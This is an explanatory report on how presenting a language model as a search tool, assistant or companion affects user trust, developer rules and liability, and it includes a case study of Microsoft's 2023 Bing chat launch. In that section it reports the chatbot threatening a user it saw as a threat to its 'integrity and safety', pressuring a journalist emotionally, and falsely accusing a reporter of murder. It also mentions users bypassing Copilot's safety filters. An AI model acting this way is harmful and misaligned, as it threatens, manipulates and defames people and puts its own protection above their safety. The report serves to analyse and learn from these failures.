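# Search tool, assistant or companion: how the way an AI model is presented shapes what it may do and who is liable for it

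## Search tool, assistant and companion: what the terms mean

A large language model is a program that has learned to write text from vast amounts of existing text. Companies usually build such a model into a product rather than sell it on its own. Product framing is the way a company presents the model to users and regulators through the product's name, interface, marketing and terms of service. The same model can be presented as a web search tool, a general assistant or a companion. The choice affects what users expect, what the developer lets the model write, and what a court may hold the company liable for.

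### Label, design, marketing and use

Product framing combines four things that may not match: label, design, marketing and use. The label is the word for the kind of product, such as "search engine" or "companion". The company usually picks it, though a regulator may pick a different one. The design is what the engineers built: the model and its training, whether it looks things up, whether it remembers earlier conversations, and whether the screen shows links or a face. Marketing is what the company tells people the product is good for. Use is what people do with it.

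Some people use Claude, the assistant of the AI developer Anthropic, for emotional support, although Anthropic did not design it for that, according to the company's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). Its researchers classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as "affective", meaning that the user came with an emotional or psychological need, for instance for coaching, counselling, relationship advice or company. Most of these conversations concerned advice and coaching, while companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The researchers also found that longer coaching and counselling sessions sometimes turned into companionship, although the person had not come for that.

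OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general assistant, but on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", a category for search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that can search the web as well as converse. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering only ChatGPT's retrieval function, not its conversational one. On that reading, ChatGPT has two labels, and which one applies depends on what the user has just asked.

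### Three kinds of product

A search tool is a product that a company presents as a way to find information on the web, whether it returns links or a written answer. An assistant is a product that a company presents as a general helper for answering questions and carrying out tasks, such as redrafting a letter or booking a table. A companion is a product that a company presents, or that people use, as a partner for friendship, romance or emotional support. This last definition includes use because people can treat a product as a companion even if nobody sold it to them as one.

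The same general language model can be used to build a search tool, an assistant or a companion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, when OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in 2024, it used a version of GPT-4o, then its main general model, that it had trained further for search. Another company could rent access to the same general model, give it a name, a personality and a memory for details such as birthdays, and sell it as a companion. Google runs AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, on a customised version of Gemini, the model family behind its chatbot of the same name. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google still calls Overviews "a different experience" from a chatbot. This is a fair description because Google built a different system around the model, which works with Google's ranking systems and has the narrower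 job of summarising what they find.

Products also move from one kind to another. In November 2026 Google began to remove the "Google Search" button from its homepage (Mehta, 2026, *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button*). It replaced the button with others for making images, uploading files and brainstorming with Gemini, and added a sidebar of the user's recent conversations in AI Mode, its chat-style search. Pressing Enter still brings up ordinary results, so the basic search has changed much less than the look of the page.

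ChatGPT, by contrast, has become more like a search tool. Users can now make it the default search engine in Chrome, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, and many already treat it as one. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises a study in which the share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, while the share about writing fell from 36% to 24%.

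### Four ways to produce an answer, and who writes the words

Before anyone types a query, Google's automated programs crawl the web and download pages, and its indexing system analyses and stores them. Its serving system then matches the query against the stored pages and ranks the results. Each link comes with a line or two of text. According to Google's documentation, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Search Result Snippets Generated Primarily From Page Content*, this text comes mainly from the page itself and sometimes from a description in the page's code. The people behind the websites therefore write nearly all the words in a list of links, and Google chooses which to show and in what order.

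An extracted snippet, which Google calls a featured snippet, is a short piece of one website that Google shows in a box, usually at the top of the page, when it judges that the piece answers the question. The words still belong to the website, but Google presents them as the answer and holds them to stricter rules than the links below. For example, a featured snippet must not contradict well-established or expert consensus on medical matters, while a page that does so can remain in the list of links. Google thus accepts more responsibility for a passage it singles out than for a link.

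An AI answer built on retrieval has a different author. Retrieval means fetching documents and giving them to the model before it writes. Google sets out its version in a guide for website owners, and the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The search system decides whether the query suits a written answer at all. Google tries to keep AI Overviews away from highly sensitive or dangerous topics.
2. The model writes related queries of its own, a technique called query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".
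3. The ranking system finds pages in Google's index that match these queries.
4. The system passes information from those pages to the model together with the user's question.
5. The model composes an answer, and the system shows links to pages that support it.

Here the websites supply most of the facts and the model writes the sentences, which can introduce errors. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) broke Overviews into 98,020 claims, checked each against the pages cited for it, and found that 11.0% lacked support. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited page, and about 7% were not addressed in the text the researchers could retrieve. An unsupported claim may still be true, and some of the missing support may have been behind paywalls. The researchers also found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in Overviews were absent from the first page of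 results for the same query, so an Overview is not just a summary of the links beneath it.

A model can produce a message that no source intended. Gray and Block describe in *Beyond the Search Bar* how an AI Overview in 2024 recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The model had drawn on an article from the satirical newspaper The Onion, which a maker of software for the fracking industry had reposted on its website. The Overview cited the repost correctly but left out every sign that it was a joke.

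A model can also answer from its training alone, without fetching anything. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well how texts continue. The model then uses those numbers to write a likely reply, a fragment of a word at a time. This process usually includes some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The model writes all the words, and no one could trace them to a particular page. The user may not notice whether an answer came from a search or from training alone. OpenAI lets ChatGPT search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, so the same text box gives both kinds of answer. When ChatGPT does search, it rewrites the question first and may use stored information about the user. In OpenAI's example, when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for good vegan restaurants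 in San Francisco.

### How developers steer a model, and three routes to court

Developers fit a model to a product mainly through safety tuning, system prompts and usage policies. Safety tuning is training that teaches the model which requests to answer, refuse or redirect, and how. Anthropic, for instance, trained Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, such as "answer only from the documents provided" or "you are Mia, a cheerful old friend". A usage policy is the developer's published list of what customers and users may do with its models. A company that builds on someone else's model can quickly write its own system prompt, but it inherits most of the safety tuning and must accept the usage policy.

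Three legal routes recur when an answer does harm:

- **Immunity for intermediaries** protects services that carry or point to other people's content. The main American version is Section 230, a 1996 law under which courts do not treat an online service as the publisher of information that others provide.
- **Defamation** allows a claim over a false statement of fact that someone communicated to a third person, at least negligently, and that damaged the claimant's reputation.
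- **Product liability** makes companies answer for injuries that defective products cause, including products with a dangerous design or without a needed warning.

### One question, four products

Suppose someone types "can I drink wine with my sleeping tablets?" into four products. The case and the replies are invented, but each product responds as its design makes likely.

A link-based search engine returns a health service's page, the manufacturer's leaflet, and perhaps a forum post by someone who says they did it without trouble. The user has to choose among them, and most people would open one or two and judge them partly by who published them. If the user trusts the forum post and comes to harm, the legal question is whether the search engine is immune as an intermediary. In the United States it very probably is, which leaves the person who wrote the post as the one who might be liable.

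In a search engine with AI answers, a paragraph may appear above those links, advising against the wine and suggesting that the user ask a pharmacist. This is more likely because the query is phrased as a question. Xu and colleagues saw Overviews on 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the rest. But Google might class the topic as too dangerous and show only links. Google says that it applies stricter standards to sources for queries about health or money, and often adds a notice to seek expert advice.

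Google also warns in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that Overviews "can and will make mistakes", and tells users to check important information in more than one place. Many users will not do so. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. The legal question is whether Google is still passing on other people's information or has become the author. Gray and Block argue that it has become the author, partly because the websites behind a garbled answer may have done nothing wrong, which would leave an injured user with nobody else to sue. Defamation is an issue only if the answer contains a false statement about a real person or firm, for instance that the tablets' maker hid deaths from regulators.

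An assistant would probably ask which tablets, what dose and how much wine, or give a general warning and offer to say more. The question then shifts from whether a drug interacts with alcohol to what this user should do tonight. Anthropic calls such requests personal guidance and studies them separately from other uses. The user is likely to send another message ("what if it's only one glass?") rather than visit a website. If the model answered from training alone, its advice was not taken from an outside page, which makes it harder for the company to claim immunity for other people's content. An injured user could argue that the assistant was a defective product, perhaps because it stated a safe amount without finding out which drug was involved.

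A companion answers in character. It might recall that the user has slept badly since a break-up, sympathise, and advise against the wine. Or it might play along with a cosy scene the user has set up and describe pouring the wine. Either way, the user will probably reply, and the conversation may move from the tablets to the break-up.

A question about alcohol and sleeping tablets can also come from someone who is thinking of suicide. For AI Mode, Google relies on search systems that try to detect when a person may be in a vulnerable situation, and in such cases it aims to show links and existing search features instead of a written reply. A companion has no page of links to show instead, so its developer has to decide in advance whether the character breaks off and what it then says. The legal question is again one of product liability, but it reaches further into the design: whether the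 company built something that lonely people would trust, advertised it to them as support, and failed to plan for users who might be suicidal.

The same user might instead ask an assistant the question at the end of a two-hour conversation about the break-up. The product would still be labelled and marketed as an assistant, but the user would be treating it much more like a companion and might trust its reply as they would a companion's.

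## What people expect from each kind of product

A person may trust an assistant differently because they have come to treat it as a companion, or because someone told them it is one. Researchers can test the second possibility by giving people the same system with different descriptions. These experiments show that a description can change what people believe about a model, but the best evidence so far shows little effect on whether they accept its answers. The interface seems to have a larger effect, especially when the answer is wrong.

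### The same system under different descriptions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed American adults without specialist knowledge of AI one of three short videos about language models. The first presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, the second presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group watched no video. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

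People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. They rated emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) higher, but not physiological ones. These shifts are modest, and a rating of 2.15 means that most people still doubted that a model has emotions, even just after watching a video that encouraged the idea.

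Of the four groups, the one that watched the companion video trusted the models' output least, with an average of 4.31, and the tool group trusted it most, with an average of 4.77. A company that wants people to believe its model's factual claims may therefore do better to present it as a tool than as a companion.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, after reading a reply from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but it did not change how often people followed Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups differed by only about two percentage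 points.

The machine video's one effect was on self-contradictory replies. Participants who had watched it followed 57% of them, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Knowing how a model produces text may help people notice when a reply makes no sense. But these were trivia questions with nothing at stake, and each participant saw one video once, whereas a companion app repeats its message every day, often to people who want to believe it.

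In two earlier experiments, people talked to the system instead of reading prepared replies. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 260 people to plan a trip with what they took to be an AI agent. A hidden human operator wrote the replies without knowing how the researchers had described the agent. The researchers described it using metaphors that differed in warmth and competence. A toddler, for example, suggests high warmth and low competence, and a shrewd executive suggests the reverse.

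When the metaphor suggested low competence, participants rated the agent as more usable and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it. Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that people compare the agent with what they expected, so an "expert" disappoints them more easily. But people who expected a warm agent liked it more and talked to it for longer. In a further study, people who had not yet used an agent were more drawn to those described as competent. Marketing that attracts users may therefore also make them more likely to be disappointed.

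According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told each of 310 participants that a mental health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives, then let them talk to it for about half an hour. Of those told it was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. People in the "caring" group also rated the chatbot's advice more highly, although the system was the same.

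According to the MIT Media Lab abstract of *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, people who perceived a caring motive also found the chatbot more trustworthy. Chen and colleagues found lower trust after the companion video, but they asked about trust in what models write, while Pataranutaporn's participants were judging a confidant. Someone may well trust a chatbot to mean well and still doubt its facts. The higher trust also comes from comparing people by what they believed, not only by what the researchers told them, and people who readily believe that a chatbot cares may be more trusting to begin with.

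### A written answer or a list of links

Comparisons between AI answers and link-based search show larger effects on behaviour. For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to choose delivery vehicles by finding, in each of five tasks, which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine that returned links. The others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that wrote an answer without citing sources.

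The AI tool roughly halved the time per task, from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four tasks, where the tool was usually right, its users chose correctly about as often as the people with links (95% against 92%). The fifth task included a vehicle whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. On that task, 93% of the people with links chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

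People followed the AI tool closely. Of its 51 users, 27 received a wrong answer to the fifth task, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle without asking again. The other 24 received accurate answers and chose correctly, often because they had split the problem into several simpler queries. Afterwards, the AI group and the comparison group rated their tools as equally reliable, and the AI group enjoyed the experience much more (4.4 out of 5, against 3.1).

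A second experiment tested a remedy with 120 people, all of whom used an AI tool. For some of them, the tool marked low-confidence measurements in red. On the difficult task, accuracy was 26% without marks, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked high-confidence measurements in green. The marks led many people to check, but more than two in five still chose wrongly.

Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind than the one Spatharioti and colleagues used in their first experiment, in spring 2023, but how people react to a mistake may have changed less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed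 five of them with the assistant. For the first four conversations, the researchers had told it to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. They then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they could not tell the two apart. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right, a difference that may be due to chance. Taking advice was reasonable because the questions were hard. In a trial run, people choosing between two options got 47% right. People who ask about wine and sleeping tablets also seldom know the answer, and they may never find out whether the advice was good.

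### Citations that few people open

Citations could in principle replace this missing feedback, because a reader can compare the answer with its source. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how citations affect trust. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities, and the researchers averaged these ratings to measure trust.

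Adding links to an AI answer raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. In some answers with links, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. People seem to have taken links as a sign of quality whether or not the links supported the answer. But adding links had a small effect, and participants could discover the single bad link in an altered answer only by clicking it.

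Li and Aral also gave one group a summary of Google's own explanation of how the feature works, including its weaknesses. On average, the summary changed neither trust nor willingness to share the answers, but it made people without a college degree more willing to share them. General notices about possible errors may therefore do little to make readers careful, which matters when courts consider what a reader would believe. Marking specific uncertain statements did lower trust, by 0.16 points.

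Outside the laboratory, people rarely open the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries on its search pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses the browsing of 900 people in the United States. They clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

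Google shows Overviews for some kinds of query more than others, so these figures cannot show that Overviews caused the drop. Overviews also reduced clicks in Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, which is stronger evidence because it was randomised. The experiment involved 1,000 users over two weeks, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). Xu and colleagues report that searches ending without a click rose by 33% in the experiment, while users were no more satisfied.

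Not clicking through to the cited pages is often sensible. Someone who wants a film's release year has little to gain from a second source. Not checking them is riskier for medical or financial questions, because the cited pages do not always support the answer.

### Separating the description from the interface and the style

A real search tool differs from a real companion in its name, its screen and its manner of writing, all at once. To find out which of these affects users, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed. The studies differ in how far they do so:

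| Experiment | What differed between groups | What can explain a difference in results |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A video about language models | The description |
| Khadpe and colleagues | A metaphor for the agent | The description, and any change it caused in the conversation |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in MIT News | A statement about the chatbot's motives | The description, and any change it caused in the conversation |
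| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | Links or a written AI answer | The interface, the information and its accuracy |
| Li and Aral, AI against ordinary search | The stated origin and the layout | Either of the two |
| Li and Aral, citations | Links added to the same AI answer | The interface |

Live conversation makes it harder to separate the effect of how a chatbot is presented from the effect of what it says. In Pataranutaporn's experiment, people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly. By the end they were reading different text from the other groups, so part of the effect came through the chatbot's replies. Prepared replies, like Theta's, avoid this problem but leave out the back-and-forth that companion users value.

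In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues varied only the form of the advice. Some participants talked with the AI assistant, and others saw only a line stating which answer it considered correct. The adviser had the same name in both cases, but the conversations persuaded people much more often. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The label "AI" may not explain this difference by itself, because the humans and the models also argued differently.

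A model's style can affect people even when they know they are talking to a machine. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) tested how a model's warmth, competence and empathy affected participants who had all been told it was AI. When the model seemed to understand what the user was thinking, people rated it higher on every measure, including trust. When it seemed to share the user's feelings, people found it more human and felt closer to it, but this did not predict trust in the same way. Friendliness without competence annoyed people. People may therefore become attached to a sympathetic companion without finding its factual claims more credible.

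### Does a search frame make people more careful?

Calling an AI product a search tool could make people either more careful or more trusting. Web users know that search results vary in quality, so the name might prompt them to compare sources. But they have also built up trust in search engines over years of use, and they might extend that trust to the AI's answers.

In the SUV experiment, the people who had links were 93% accurate, which is the best evidence for a habit of checking. They had to visit pages and put the figures together themselves, and this protected them from the model's error. But the product's name cannot explain their advantage, because the researchers called both products search tools. People who used the "AI-generated search tool" accepted its wrong answers without a second query. Some participants complained that it gave no sources, so they may have had the habit of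 checking but no easy way to check.

Li and Aral's comparison of AI and ordinary search suggests that people's trust in ordinary search can carry over to AI-written text presented as a search result. The researchers showed one group AI-written text in the layout of a Google featured snippet and told them that AI had not created it. This group was more willing to share the text than people who knew its origin, by 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. They also spent about 2.5 seconds less on each question and clicked less.

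Their trust was also higher, but by only 0.04 points, which may be due to chance. When Li and Aral randomly reassigned participants to groups in 500 simulated runs, a gap at least that large appeared in about 27% of them. The main analysis had made the result look stronger, probably because it treated nine ratings from the same person as independent. The difference in sharing passed the same test, but it may reflect distrust of AI rather than trust in search, since one group was told that AI had written the text and the other was told that it had not.

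The browsing data also fit inherited trust better than a habit of checking, because people rarely open the cited sources even on Google's results page. But the data do not show whether the same people would check more or less in an assistant. None of these experiments gave people the same AI answer under the names "search tool", "assistant" and "companion". A direct test would vary only the name, keep the answer, links and layout identical, and include an error that people could find by reading the cited page. It would then count how many people open the page and correct the answer.

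## The Bing chat launch of 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and presented it as a better way to search. Within days some users were having very long conversations with it, and in a few of these the chatbot declared its love for the user or threatened them. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. The case left a full record of what the company planned for a search tool, what people did with it instead, and how the company reacted, though it was not a controlled experiment.

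### A search engine that could chat

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing and a new version of its Edge browser on 7 February, calling the two an "AI copilot for the web". It estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches go unanswered, because people ask complex questions of a tool that works best for finding websites. Chat was meant to help with those questions by letting someone planning a trip or choosing a television keep asking for more detail until they had a complete answer, with links to follow. The chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model, an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft described as "customized specifically for search".

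The same announcement offered help with writing emails, preparing for job interviews and making up trivia quizzes, which are not search in the ordinary sense. In *The new Bing* (2023), a post for advertisers from the same day, Microsoft said it expected to learn what users want through "deep conversational engagement". It was therefore telling advertisers that the conversation itself had value, while telling the public that chat would get them to an answer.

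Microsoft had been testing chatbots under the code name Sydney since late 2020, at first in India and with older models. In November 2022, eleven weeks before the public launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was misbehaving. According to the complaint, when the user threatened to report the chatbot, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you."

### What the leaked instructions asked for

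The chatbot's system prompt leaked within days of the launch, and Microsoft confirmed that it was genuine. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, a blog post on the chatbot's first week, reproduces the text. It defines Sydney as the chat mode of Bing search and adds that Sydney "identifies as 'Bing Search', not an assistant". Many of the rules fit that role:

- Sydney should search the web whenever the user wants information, whatever the model already knows.
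- It should tie factual statements to search results and add nothing when the results fall short.
- It should treat a message made up of keywords as a search query.

Other rules fit a search engine less well. Sydney's replies were supposed to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". It could write poems, stories, songs and parodies of celebrities. After every reply, it had to suggest what the user might type next. The safety rules covered harmful requests, copyright and hurtful jokes, but not users who asked about the chatbot's feelings or talked to it for two hours.

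### Quarrels, threats and a declaration of love

One of the first conversations to spread online began as an ordinary search for showings of the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot had the year wrong, so it replied that the film was not out yet, and then defended the mistake. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, later accused the user of wasting its time, and finally demanded an apology. When another user pointed out that it could not remember earlier conversations, the chatbot wrote a long lament about lost memories and ended by asking why it had to be Bing Search. Willison at first thought such screenshots looked like pranks, but judged them genuine because they resembled so many others.

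Journalists had similar experiences. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, the chatbot declared its love for him and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. *Bing Unbound* quotes it as writing, "You're married, but you love me." Fortune (2023) cites a Washington Post report that the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" when it learned it was talking to a journalist. It also accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s, with no real evidence.

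The best-known threat was to Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's leaked instructions. Von Hagen asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of them as a person. It searched the web, found von Hagen's posts about its rules, and called von Hagen a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". It added that its rules mattered more than not harming von Hagen, but that it would not harm von Hagen unless von Hagen harmed it first.

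### Microsoft's account of the first week

About a week after the launch, Microsoft reviewed it in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. Testers in more than 169 countries had given 71% of the AI answers a thumbs up. They liked the citations, but answers that needed very recent data, such as live sports scores, did worse. For questions about figures in financial reports, Microsoft planned to give the model four times as much source material.

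The 71% figure is weak evidence of quality. It presumably covers only answers that someone chose to rate, and people often fail to notice wrong answers, as the SUV experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues showed. Microsoft itself may have missed some errors in its launch demonstration. Willison reports that Dmitri Brereton checked the demonstration and found that the chatbot had made up many of the figures in a summary of the clothing company Gap's accounts.

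Microsoft also acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone". It said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes took on the user's tone. Microsoft expected few people to run into the second problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

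People were also using chat for "social entertainment", which Microsoft called a good example of a new technology finding a market the company "didn't fully envision". At that point, Microsoft treated the unplanned use as a promising discovery as well as a problem.

### Five turns, then start again

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day. A turn is one message from the user and one reply. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. That is still a lot of conversations for a product that Microsoft planned to open to millions of people.

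Microsoft also restricted what the chatbot would talk about. It programmed the chatbot to end the conversation when a user asked about its feelings. It also added instructions for the chatbot to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience, and to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user.

A cap on conversation length could help because the model writes a likely continuation of all the text it receives. Each time the user sends a message, the system sends the model one long text containing the system prompt, the conversation so far and any search results. At the first message, most of that text is usually Microsoft's instructions and search results, so the likely continuation is a reply like a search engine's. After an hour of quarrelling, the same instructions are followed by a very long quarrel, which makes another angry message much more likely.

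The chatbot's own replies add to the effect, because each one becomes part of the text that the model continues. Once the chatbot has written that it feels hurt, another hurt reply fits the conversation better than a plain answer about cinema times. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, Microsoft also found that in long sessions the model sometimes confused the user's questions, the searches and its own answers with one another.

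This account fits the two causes Microsoft gave, but the company published no measurements to support them. Later experiments on warm personas and long conversations test parts of the account more directly. Conversation length also cannot explain the threat to von Hagen. That reply was probably the chatbot's first, because it opens with the greeting that the instructions reserved for the start of a conversation. The threat was provoked by von Hagen's posts about the leaked rules, which the chatbot's search had fetched.

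When a conversation reached the cap, the user had to clear it and start again, so the instructions again made up a large part of the model's input. In the *Avatar* conversation, as Willison quotes it, the chatbot's first five replies are polite, although it already has the year wrong, and the accusations come later. A cap of five turns would have prevented the quarrel but not the factual error.

The cap also pushed the product back towards search, although Microsoft hadn't renamed it. Five turns were enough to find a film time or compare two televisions, but not to work on something long. In a Microsoft forum post, *Please consider increasing the number of interactions with Bing Chat*, DaleRoss (2023) describes using the chatbot to draft a programming course and a video script before the cap, and being unable to do either afterwards. The chatbot asked questions, and answering them used up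 the turns. After a restart, it offered to pick up where they had left off, but wrongly suggested that they had been making something like a chocolate cake.

### How Microsoft loosened the limits

Microsoft began raising the cap within four days. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it reported that many users wanted longer chats back, and raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. Neowin (2023) reported the increase of 8 March, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported the largest increase.

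| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By September | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also announced on 21 February that it would soon stop counting normal searches towards the chat limit, which would then apply only to conversations. Until then, a query typed into the ordinary search interface could use up part of a user's chat allowance.

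About a week later, Microsoft let users choose how the chatbot wrote. "Precise" gave shorter answers focused on search, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" came in between. Users could now decide, within limits, how much the product behaved like a search engine. In the same update, Microsoft reduced some behaviour that had unnecessarily constrained replies or made the chatbot seem defensive, and promised more engaging replies.

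In May 2023 Microsoft opened the preview to everyone and announced a move from single sessions to saved, "persistent chats" that people could return to. By September, users rarely reached the cap. OnMSFT quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, as writing that "nobody hits 30". He said the cap was mainly meant to slow down automated programs and remind users to start afresh when the subject changes.

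### From Bing Chat to Copilot

Microsoft brought its chatbots together under the name Copilot in the autumn of 2023, renaming Bing Chat in November. The name suggested a helper rather than a place to look things up. In February 2024 users found prompts that made Copilot produce threats and messages encouraging suicide, as Sydney might have done. Microsoft said these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody using the service as intended would see such responses.

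In October 2024 Microsoft separated the consumer version of Copilot from Bing and gave it a new interface and a warm tone. It described Copilot as a companion that would offer encouragement as well as feedback and advice. In April 2025 it added an optional memory for facts about the user, and in October 2025 it added Mico, an animated character that reacted visually while people talked to Copilot aloud. The aim was to give Copilot "a personality and identity". Microsoft was now promoting warmth and memory as features, less than three years after it had stopped its chatbot from discussing feelings and wiped each conversation after five turns.

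In its terms of service, Microsoft described Copilot as for entertainment only and told people not to rely on it for important advice. This is hard to reconcile with marketing that presented Copilot as a source of advice.

In August 2026 Microsoft changed direction again and began to merge the consumer app with the one it sells to businesses. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, reports that most of the changes affected consumers, and lists group chats, podcasts and the Deep Research feature among the losses. Bishop (2026), in *Farewell, Mico*, counts Mico among Microsoft's discontinued characters, including the paperclip Clippy. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*, however, Mico is moving to a tutoring feature, and people can still talk to Copilot aloud without the character.

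Copilot is now mainly a tool for work. *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) describes a single app for chatting, writing code and handing over tasks. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) presents it as "intelligence built for work". Microsoft says it combined these functions to simplify the product, and Herrera also cites competition with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither reason concerns people growing too attached to a companion.

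The 2023 cap was meant to keep the chatbot in its role. Today's limits on chat depend on computing capacity and on what the user pays. Microsoft lets people chat for free as far as capacity allows, and those who reach a limit can pay for more or come back later.

### Did the search frame fail, or the testing?

Presenting the chatbot as a search tool may have failed because its design invited conversation. The label and part of the system prompt described it as search, but most of what users saw on the screen did not. The chatbot greeted people, wrote in the first person, used smiling faces and suggested what to type next. Microsoft had also instructed it to be entertaining and advertised it as a creative writer. People responded to all this more than to the word "Bing". Microsoft's surprise that people used the chatbot for "social entertainment" suggests that its planners had taken the label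 more seriously than users did.

But the design cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT invited conversation at least as much. By February 2023 it had been public for over two months and had far more users, yet, as Willison pointed out, it had produced nothing like Bing's run of bizarre replies. Willison guessed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's judgements of its answers, while Microsoft had relied mainly on written instructions. The leaked prompt is weak evidence for this, since a company can use both methods. The comparison still suggests that an inviting design gave people a reason to talk for hours, while something in the model or its training caused the bizarre replies.

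The other explanation is that Microsoft tested too little, whatever it called the product. Microsoft conceded that its internal testing would not typically produce such "long and intricate" sessions. It argued that this was why it ran a limited public preview, and in May 2023 it still credited real-world testing with the product's success. A few hundred employees will never try everything that the public tries, but a two-hour conversation and an argument about a film are obvious things to test. Microsoft had also been warned by the forum complaint of November 2022 and by its experience with Tay, a chatbot it withdrew from Twitter in 2016 after 16 hours because users had provoked it into offensive posts.

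Later events also support this explanation. Microsoft raised the cap from five turns to 30 within months, which the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi credited to "steady progress with quality of experience", according to Neowin. The old behaviour did not return on a similar scale, as it should have if long conversations in themselves had been the problem.

The search label may have contributed to the poor testing, however. A team that believes it is building a search engine will tend to test short factual queries and focus on the usual risks of search. The safeguards in the launch announcement concern misinformation, blocked content, data safety and discrimination, all familiar from search, and do not mention long or emotional conversations. Microsoft has not published its test plans, so this is an inference. If it is right, the label had a considerable effect on the people who decided what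 to test, though little on users.

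## How developers' rules vary with the product

A product's label has less effect than one might expect on developers' published rules about what a model may write. The rules on the most serious harms apply whatever the product is called. Rules on romance, elections and medical advice vary more, but often with the user's age or the company running the product rather than with its label.

### From approving apps to judging results

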